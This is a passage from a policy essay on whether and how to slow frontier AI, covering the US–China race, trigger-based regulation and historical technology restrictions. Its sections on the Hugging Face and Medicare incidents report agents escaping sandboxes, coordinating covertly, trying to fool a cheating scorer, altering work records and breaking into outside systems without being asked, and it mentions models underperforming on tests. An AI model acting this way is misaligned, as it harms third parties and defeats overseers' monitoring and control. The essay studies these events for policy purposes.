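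In the two-speed model, the effect of an American slowdown depends on how much Chinese developers slow down too. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind, so that they would build the dangerous model in month 30, and American companies halve the speed of their capability research. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they still build it in month 30, six months before the safeguards are ready. The slowdown has halved the unprotected period, but the first dangerous model is Chinese, and American safeguards such as better alignment methods will help only if its developers adopt them. If half of Chinese progress depends on American models and slows with them, Chinese developers build the dangerous model in month 40 or later, after the safeguards are ready.

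Nobody knows how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on copying. That share could also change, because a country that can no longer copy has more reason to invest in its own research. If Chinese developers caught up, they would have little left to copy, but by then they would no longer need to.

Opponents of slowing down think the United States would risk losing a lead over China that it needs to keep. In a paper about where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic considered compute their main advantage. According to The Decoder, the paper cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

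The best argument that America can slow down without falling behind China rests on its advantage in compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about three and a half times as much as a Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, he thinks the extra compute would let the American lab do research about 1.9 times as fast. If both labs started with the same share of their compute in research, the American lab could cut its research compute to less than a third and still keep pace. It could use the freed compute for safety, security and customers.

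The calculation would be less favourable if China pooled its companies' chips in one project and the United States didn't, or if export controls failed. Parrack discusses both possibilities. The calculation also limits how far the United States can slow down alone. The country might be able to slow to China's speed, but a near halt, which works best in Gan's model, would let China pull ahead, no matter how many chips American data centres were using to serve customers.

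Some people doubt that a lead of a few months deserves so much worry. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. His doubt is reasonable for today's models, but it is less reassuring if AI can soon speed up its own development, because a lead of a few months could then grow quickly.

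Chinese espionage could also erase the American lead without any slowdown. Parrack argues that the lead is largely an illusion if China can steal a model or its algorithms overnight, and that companies need time to secure their systems against attacks by a state. He points out that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might set companies back less than it seems.

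However, the effects of better security and a domestic slowdown on Chinese progress partly overlap. If American companies stopped Chinese developers from copying their models, Chinese progress would slow at once, but a later American slowdown would not slow it much further. A government that wants to do both has to estimate how fast China could advance without copying American models, and it can't infer that from the current gap between the two countries' models.

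## Can harms be named in time to regulate them?

A rule against a particular harm protects people only if legislators identify the harm, pass the rule and bring it into force before the damage is serious. Supporters of targeted regulation expect that legislators can usually do this in time, because dangerous abilities should cause small harms before large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect hospitals, banks and courts to have years to adapt.

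People who want to slow AI expect much less warning. MIRI's researchers think superintelligence could create dangers that nobody can describe yet. Leicht thinks companies may replace their models before Congress finishes a bill about them.

Events can partly test these predictions. If supporters of targeted rules are right, people will have described a harm well before it happens, and the early cases will be mild. If they are wrong, harms will take forms that no rule covers, or models will become dangerous faster than a legislature can act. In 2026 there was evidence for both views.

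### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI, each a model working through a task by itself, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

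OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't be used to get the flag.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task used that service to leave a message asking for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

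The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could have submitted a correct answer to any task. But some had read the research paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. Hundreds then looked for ways to fool the scorer. They tried to swap the target programs for weaker ones and to alter the records of their own work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

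About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Many had noted in their written reasoning that this was outside their assigned task. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging system. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Amodei treats the attack as a reason to slow down, but accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

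Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, but OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack to their own agents until 20 July. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that by the time OpenAI noticed, the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

There had been signs for two months. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the software service, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the tests.

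### Whether any rule had named the harm

Legislators had already named much of this harm. Breaking into computers has been a federal crime in the United States since the 1980s, but the main statute punishes people who do it intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, came much closer. Its list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Large developers must publish how they manage these risks, even for models they use only internally. But the developers choose their own precautions, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could probably have complied and still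 run the July tests as it did.

The European Union's rules for the most capable models also cover cyberattacks and loss of control, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until three weeks after the attack. The rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

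So the harm had a name in at least two laws, but neither seems to have required the precautions that would have prevented it.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach, partly from emails that a minister released in Parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked the Medicare site and took both public and non-public data.

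OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, they emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency opened the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Again, the damage was slight. The agent accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He was worried because nobody had asked the agent to break in. The government ordered an inquiry into, among other things, whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. Lawyers at the Australian firm Sparke Helmore have examined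 how existing criminal and privacy laws might apply when an AI system gains unauthorised access to data.

A legislature can treat small harms as warnings only if somebody tells it about them. Australia's government could not have started work on a law in July because it didn't know anything had happened. It now plans to introduce one in 2027. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so there may be many more warnings. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones.

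### How fast models learned to break into networks

Outsiders have measured AI's progress at hacking fairly closely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can take them over. Its small network, The Last Ones, has weak defences. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed half the steps on average. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI found that this version could also take over a second network that no model had beaten before.

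AISI spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with help from a security firm. It follows many best practices for defending a network, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that played a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, failed every time.

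GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

A real company would be a harder target in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, AISI tested models on a strong network in November, seven months after the first success against a weak one in April.

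AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, a measure like the one Whitfill and colleagues studied for software. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a bill took 18 months to pass, tasks would by then be about five times as long at the slower rate and 14 times as long at the faster one.

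Rules for the leading companies also have limited time to work before others can copy what those companies built. Recent models that anyone can download are about as good at hacking as the best closed models were 4 to 7 months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

### How long rules take

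| What changed | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the most capable models | Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Commission can enforce the duties, August 2026 | 63 months |
| California's frontier AI law | A senator introduces an earlier version, February 2024 | The law takes effect, January 2026 | 23 months |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Commission proposes the wider amendment, November 2025 | The ban applies, December 2026 | 12 months |
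| AISI's simulated networks | A model first beats the small one, April 2026 | Two models beat the hardest one, by November 2026 | 7 months |

The European duties took so long partly because legislators added them only after ChatGPT appeared, and the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will take even longer. California's governor vetoed the earlier bill in September 2024, and its sponsor then introduced a milder one. The nudification ban was quick because it covered one obvious harm and legislators could add it to an amendment they were already considering.

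Legislators can take years to close a gap even after officials have pointed it out. Services Australia, which runs Australia's Medicare, noted in plans it made in 2022 that it couldn't force other organisations to tell it about stolen Medicare numbers. Three years later, the federal auditor was still recommending that it be given that power, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

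Even the fastest of these laws took longer than models took to get from the weak network to the strong one. But this comparison is a little unfair, because legislators don't have to write a new law each time models improve. The nudification ban will cover next year's apps too. A duty to monitor agents during tests would have applied to OpenAI's agents in July even if nobody had imagined a message board. Rapid progress does more damage to rules that depend on technical details, such as a list of required tests.

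### What the incidents support

Supporters of targeted rules can fairly say that people foresaw the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers had warned for years about AI systems that cheat on tests and escape their developers' control. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), called the attack "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

OpenAI also had a remedy, software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running during these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that models in ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. A rule requiring monitoring during internal tests might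 therefore have prevented the attack while hardly slowing AI.

These are OpenAI's judgements of its own safeguards, and it had improved the monitor using what it learned from the attack. Greenblatt (2026) notes that the independent investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

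People who want limits on pace can reply that nobody predicted the form the attack would take. A regulator writing rules in 2025 would probably have told companies to isolate their agents. OpenAI had isolated them and tested the isolation, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Only 60 days passed between the first note in May and the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI's leaders didn't understand the danger in that time, a legislature couldn't have either. A law that only required tests before a model went on sale wouldn't have covered this case.

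The proposed limits on pace probably would not have prevented this attack, though. The agents were taking a safety test. Companies may run such tests during a waiting period, and requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research would encourage them to do so. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute could also have left its monitors off.

A delay would have helped if OpenAI had used it to extend its monitoring. After the attack, the company paused part of its training and began to require monitoring whenever it trained or tested models that had access to tools and were at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It could have required this monitoring in May without slowing its research much.

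The two breaches therefore support rules that apply inside companies more than they support a slower pace, since a company can switch on a monitor in a day. AISI's results give more support to slowing down, because hospitals and small businesses need far longer to repair their networks, and models that can attack those networks may soon be free to download.

### Rules with triggers

Legislators can save time by agreeing on a response before they need it. Under a trigger-based rule, they pass the law now, but a duty begins only when a specified event happens. American stock exchanges work this way. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. This happened automatically four times in March 2020.

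An official with emergency powers can also act quickly, but has to decide to use them. The US Federal Aviation Administration could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after one crashed in October 2018, but did not do so until March 2019, three days after a second crash.

Suppose a law in force by early 2026 had required every large developer to monitor its agents during all tests once any company's model beat The Last Ones. The duty would have begun in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the trigger had been beating a network as strong as Zero Energy, the duty would have begun four months after the attack. The law would also have had to cover the whole industry, because an Anthropic model was the first to beat The Last Ones and OpenAI's agents carried out the attack.

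A law triggered by a test result has to specify how officials run the test. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so a law that required success in most attempts would not have covered it. AISI also limited how much text each model could process, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An official who set a lower limit might have concluded that the model was harmless.

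Tests also become less useful over time. Zero Energy took five months to build and can no longer show which of the two OpenAI models is better at getting in. METR has found the same problem with abilities that matter for automated research, which it describes as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A legislature would do better to appoint a body that can replace the tests than to write one test into law.

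The EU's AI Act already has a trigger of this kind. It presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the Commission can change. Compute is easier to measure than hacking ability, but it is a worse guide to danger. For example, training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the threshold.

The trigger must also come early enough for people to respond. Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 100 hours, and companies need six months to install safeguards. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the duty to install safeguards has to begin when models can complete tasks of about 41 hours. Someone who relied on AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months would have set the trigger at 59 hours, and the safeguards would have been ready about two and a half months late.

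Serious incidents could be triggers too, but companies would have to look for and report them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records. If every discovery automatically halted a company's research, its staff would have a strong reason not to search. A law could reduce this problem by punishing companies more for failing to look or reporting late than for an incident they found and disclosed promptly. Embedded evaluators could check whether companies had looked.

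Finally, somebody has to decide what happens after an alarm and who can call it off. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity when its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert about it, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue avoids a long argument while agents are still running.

False alarms make such a rule more expensive. If nine alarms in ten are false and each pause costs $2 million (both numbers are invented), a company spends $20 million for every real problem it catches. That is worthwhile if the average real problem would do more than $20 million in damage. A month's halt across the industry would cost far more, so it would need a trigger that rarely goes off by mistake.

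People who disagree about slowing AI could support the same trigger, since the response could be anything from better monitoring to a pause. They would still have to argue about which response to choose, but they could weigh its drawbacks before an emergency. This might prevent a panic in which Leicht expects politicians to choose the bluntest measure available.

A trigger can't help with a danger that gives no sign in advance. Hacking agents have already caused several small incidents, but the first successful attack with an engineered virus could start an epidemic. The trigger for that danger would therefore have to be a model's test result, and a model that detected the test and underperformed wouldn't set off the trigger. A legislator who thinks that is likely has to choose between limiting AI development before there is clear evidence of danger and accepting the risk.

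## Do governments tend to restrict new technology too much or too little?

Anyone who asks a legislature for a pause, a speed limit or a trigger has to guess how it will respond. A campaign for a six-month halt to AI could lead to one that lasts for decades if governments usually overreact to new technology, or to nothing stronger than a promise if companies usually get their way.

### The base rate of overregulation

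Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI company, thinks societies restrict most technologies more than they should. He struggles to name one that they clearly restrict too little, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to be an exception. If he is right, people who campaign for more rules are pushing governments further past the right level.

The harm done by restricting technology too much or too little matters as well as how often governments do each. Suppose (with invented numbers) there is an 80% chance that governments will restrict AI too much, in which case a campaign for more rules does one unit of harm. There is a 20% chance that they will restrict it too little, in which case the campaign prevents ten units. On average the campaign prevents two units of harm and causes 0.8, so it is worthwhile even though governments usually overregulate. Barnett would reject the estimate of ten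 units because he finds the arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe abstract, and he gives a lot of weight to the cures and wealth that people alive today would lose. His conclusion therefore depends at least as much on his estimate of the danger as on how often governments overregulate.

The base rate of restriction also depends on which technologies you count. Most face no ban, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reply to Barnett, because hardly anyone fears technologies like ballpoint pens or solar panels. Technologies that sound frightening often face bans or crippling rules. AI frightens many people, so comparing it with other frightening technologies supports Barnett's view.

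Landau-Taylor (2025), however, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that whenever the US government has become convinced in the past hundred years that a powerful new technology was important, it has developed the technology for military purposes. Campaigners who persuade officials that AI will decide the future may therefore get a weapons programme instead of a slowdown. The history of nuclear physics supports both men, since the United States built more than 30,000 nuclear warheads and then almost stopped building nuclear power stations.

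### Warnings that governments ignored

The best evidence against Barnett comes from pollution and dangerous chemicals. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects cases where governments acted years too late. In 1956 Japanese doctors identified a severe disease around Minamata Bay, and investigators traced it to waste from a chemical factory. The government did not stop the pollution or ban people from eating the fish. The company, Chisso, kept discharging mercury until 1968. By 2011 there were 2,273 officially recognised patients.

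The pesticide DBCP is a similar case. By 1961 laboratory experiments had shown that it shrank rodents' testicles, but American farmers could still use it. In 1977 workers who made it noticed that they could not father children. Companies improved conditions in American factories and kept selling it in Latin America, Africa and the Philippines.

The agency also examined 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating a danger that didn't exist. It agreed with the critics in only four, according to PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk. Irish Environment, an online magazine, lists the four as the American response to swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight. This suggests that people who complain of overregulation are nearly always wrong.

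The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A critic explains on the website of Cambridge Network that the agency counted a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists had high confidence that the risk was low. This excluded any rule about a danger that scientists still dispute, however much the rule cost. The agency also assessed whether the danger existed, while Barnett asks whether the rules did more harm than good. Nuclear reactors can melt down, for example, but rules to prevent meltdowns can still be too strict.

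The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its cases involve early warnings that people ignored. Such a collection can't show how often people ignore warnings, and Grace's list of abandoned technologies has the same limitation. Governments clearly restrict technology too little in some cases and too much in others. They seem most likely to act late when a harm builds up slowly and a profitable company disputes the evidence, and most likely to go too far after a dramatic accident. AI could produce either situation.

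### How a pause might become indefinite

In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market, with no fixed date for lifting them. Legislators might openly ban it, as many have done with human cloning. They might also keep extending a pause they had meant to be short, or set requirements so strict that nobody could meet them.

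He thought a generic pause would be hard to end. If a law demanded proof that an AI wasn't hiding its intentions, researchers wouldn't have that proof in six months and might not have it in several decades. The overhang would also grow, and people would be more reluctant to end the pause the bigger the jump they expected to follow. Others who wanted to protect jobs or disliked change would campaign to keep the pause after safety researchers were ready to lift it.

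Barnett objected mainly to what a very long pause would require. Countries have failed to close tax havens, although most of them would gain from doing so. A country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. Because dangerous models would also become cheap to train, he concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state. He was much less sure about a brief pause, and was sympathetic to requiring liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems.

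AI Impacts offers the strongest reply, because it accepts that regulation could stop AI for decades and argues that life would go on much as before. No American nuclear plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023, because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were too expensive. The economy grew through other industries, though someone who learned in 1978 of the coming gap might have predicted a nuclear war or a world government.

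On this view, a long pause doesn't need a police state because innovation is hard to move. It usually happens in a few cities that have investors, trained people and reliable laws, and a country that ignores international rules tends to lack all three. Countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. During the pandemic, Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research had stayed in the West. If investors and researchers left AI during a long pause, algorithms would also improve more slowly than Barnett assumed.

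This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Chinese developers are now only months behind American ones, so AI has at least two centres of innovation, and a law that shut down one would not stop the other. A country that kept building reactors also had little prospect of overtaking its rivals in everything else, whereas one that kept developing AI might. AI Impacts says most of its precedents lasted about 50 years, which is too short to show whether a ban could survive for centuries.

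Even if the reply is right about police states, it supports Barnett's prediction that a pause could last much longer than its sponsors intended. Some campaigners would welcome that, but those who want a pause of only a year or two should write the conditions for ending it into the law.

### Four restrictions and how they ended

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into bacteria. Seven months later about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with guidelines. The guidelines allowed most experiments under containment that matched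 the risk and prohibited only the most dangerous ones.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into official rules in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as experience suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared. The rules caused some inconvenience but seem to have done little harm overall. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to use a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. A rival team avoided this problem by building the gene from chemicals, and Americans could buy the resulting insulin within about five years.

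The American government defined its 2014 pause on gain-of-function research almost as precisely. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air between mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects at first, but officials later let ten of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such projects one at a time. Some virologists complained that the pause had delayed work they needed for testing MERS vaccines.

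The exact wording of the pause also caused difficulties. In 2016 officials decided that the pause didn't cover a project in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH has since said that the viruses in that project were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have caused the pandemic, but many supporters of the pause would have wanted it to cover the project. The argument continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous research of this kind.

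Regulators restricted nuclear power in the United States without banning it, by adding one safety requirement after another, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had forecast that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but AI Impacts reports that the share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. Regulation was only one reason, since demand for electricity grew more slowly than power companies had expected, interest rates rose, and companies had cancelled many orders before the accident.

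Coal supplied much of the electricity that reactors might have produced, and its smoke kills people every year. This harm is easier to measure in Germany, which closed reactors that already worked. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because power stations burned more coal.

European governments were vaguer about genetically modified crops. They stopped approving new ones in 1998, and the following year five of them announced that they would block approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. They had not found that any particular crop was dangerous. Approvals resumed in 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay. But more than half of EU countries later banned farmers from growing such crops, and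 the only genetically modified crop that European farmers grow commercially is a type of maize approved in 1998.

The greatest harm may have been to people outside Europe. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay to Golden Rice, which scientists modified to provide vitamin A. Opponents of modified crops caused only part of that delay, as breeders also had trouble producing varieties that yielded enough rice.

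### Whether precise restrictions end better

These four cases suggest that precise restrictions end sooner and do less harm than general hostility to a technology. Adding four more restrictions, all of which Barnett has cited, weakens the pattern.

| Restriction | Precisely drawn? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Yes | Guidelines replaced it after seven months |
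| American order to the company 23andMe to stop selling genetic health reports, 2013 | Yes | Regulators began approving reports in 2015 |
| Funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Yes | Individual reviews replaced it after three years |
| Germany's three-month shutdown of its oldest reactors, 2011 | Yes | They never reopened, and the last German reactors closed in 2023 |
| Nuclear tests above ground, banned by treaty in 1963 | Yes | Still in force |
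| Cloning people | Yes | Still illegal in many countries |
| New genetically modified crops in Europe, 1998 | No | Approvals resumed after six years, but farmers grow almost none |
| Nuclear power in the United States | No | Almost no new plants for decades |

Germany's nuclear shutdown is the hardest case for the view that precise drafting keeps a restriction temporary. It covered particular reactors, had an end date and came with a safety review, yet it became permanent because most Germans already wanted to give up nuclear power. The Asilomar moratorium ended quickly, and many of the scientists who had called for it wanted to do the experiments it paused. The attitude of the people who decide when to lift a restriction may matter more than its wording. People who don't hate a technology may also restrict it more precisely, in which case their attitude explains both the wording and the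 quick ending.

Eight cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Only the first three restrictions in the table ended in a way that let the work resume widely, and all three were precise. But six of the eight restrictions were precise, so there would be a 36% chance that all three would be precise even if precision made no difference. The cases also aren't a random sample, because people remember dramatic bans better than ones that officials quietly lifted.

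Ending a restriction quickly isn't always good. Hardly anyone wants countries to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so the 1963 treaty banning them is a success partly because it has lasted. But legislators can learn from the table that an end date won't protect a technology that most voters want to stop.

Many of the people who ask for restraint on AI also build it and want to continue, as was true of recombinant DNA, and much of the public is afraid of it, as with nuclear power. But AI companies are competing for a market worth trillions of dollars, which the scientists at Asilomar were not, and they may lobby hard to end any restriction early.

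### How companies and governments responded in 2026

Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown showed that commercial pressure doesn't always stop companies from asking for restraint. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes how his rivals responded. Sam Altman supported pacing and said that American competitive pressure could never justify recklessness, though he expected progress to remain rapid. OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to accept embedded evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, even though the chief scientist of Meta AI had signed the employees' request in July.

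Governments were less enthusiastic about slowing AI. A September TechRadar article, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, reports that President Trump refused to slow down because China could catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. China's government dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman warned that confrontation would disrupt efforts to govern AI internationally.

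Amodei's essay helps explain China's response. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the plan was meant to keep China behind. The stag hunt that Grace and Carlsmith described depends on trust, and Amodei gave Chinese officials little reason to trust him when he wanted China to cooperate but urged America to stay ahead. Still, China's public rebuke is weak evidence about what it would accept, because it doesn't rule out private negotiation.

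In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks commercial pressure is the main obstacle. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but points out that Amodei was preparing to take Anthropic public at the time and wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already followed many of the practices its rivals would have to adopt. He also argues that the company could abandon them when they became inconvenient.

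Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. In response to the comparison with bank supervisors, he says that banks admit supervisors only because governments require it. Evaluators in an AI company would also work beside people who earn far more. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much, he expects that they would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. If the company's investors paid them as well as its staff, they would hardly be independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse in 2001.

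This is a strong argument against voluntary inspection, but a much weaker one against inspection required by law. A government could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on AI companies, and bar them for several years from joining a company they had inspected. Amodei moved in this direction in his November principles, where he asked for embedded evaluators in legislation. Karpf would still object to letting the industry design the law, and the history of chemical regulation supports his objection. The European Environment Agency describes how American producers of beryllium, a metal that causes lung disease, hired public relations firms to dispute the evidence that the legal limit was too weak.

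The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence is close to what Karpf feared. It is one page long, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it relies partly on oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

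The accord mentions possible future laws, so it could be a first step like the Asilomar guidelines, which NIH made official a year later. But NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke its rules, and the accord gives no one a comparable power. Basu notes that on the day the companies signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

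So far, the federal government's response to frontier AI looks nothing like the overreaction Barnett predicted, though New York's pause on large data centres looks closer to it. If frontier models are as dangerous as Amodei believes, American governments are restricting AI both too much and too little, because they have blocked some data centres but let companies train any model they like in the others. A single base rate for overregulation can't describe that combination very well.

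### What the public wants

Most Americans' views are closer to Amodei's than to Trump's. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and that the concern about speed crossed party lines.

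In the poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast, but this doesn't show that they would vote for a slowdown. The question didn't mention the possibility of more expensive services, delayed cures or Chinese competition. Other answers suggest what people want from slower AI. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives about the same figure for protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

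A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. A nine-month wait before new models could do AI research might reassure a safety researcher, but it would do little for the driver. Politicians who take the 64% as support for pacing may find that many of those voters wanted rules about jobs.

### Good policy but bad politics?

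In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (2023), the policy researcher Stephen Clare advised campaigners to learn from people who stop houses from being built in England. The most effective of them, members of the Campaign to Protect Rural England, don't call themselves opponents of housing. They ask for homes that are affordable and attractive and don't destroy habitats, and few politicians want to argue with those requests. Clare suggested that people who fear AI should likewise stop asking for a halt and instead demand safety audits, ethics reviews, economic and environmental assessments, and compensation for workers who lose their jobs. If companies couldn't meet these demands, AI development would pause anyway.

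Clare first wrote about rules that "ostensibly aim" to prevent harm. The next day he removed "ostensibly" from the post and said that campaigners wanted safe progress. The revised post describes ordinary safety law, whereas the original comes close to the proposal to slow AI with stupid regulations.

His example also shows how a list of reasonable demands can become a general restriction. England never banned new houses, but its planning rules have made homes scarce and expensive for decades. American nuclear regulation grew similarly. Campaigners who followed Clare's advice might get a law that was more popular but also harder to repeal, because a pause that nobody had voted for would have no agreed end point.

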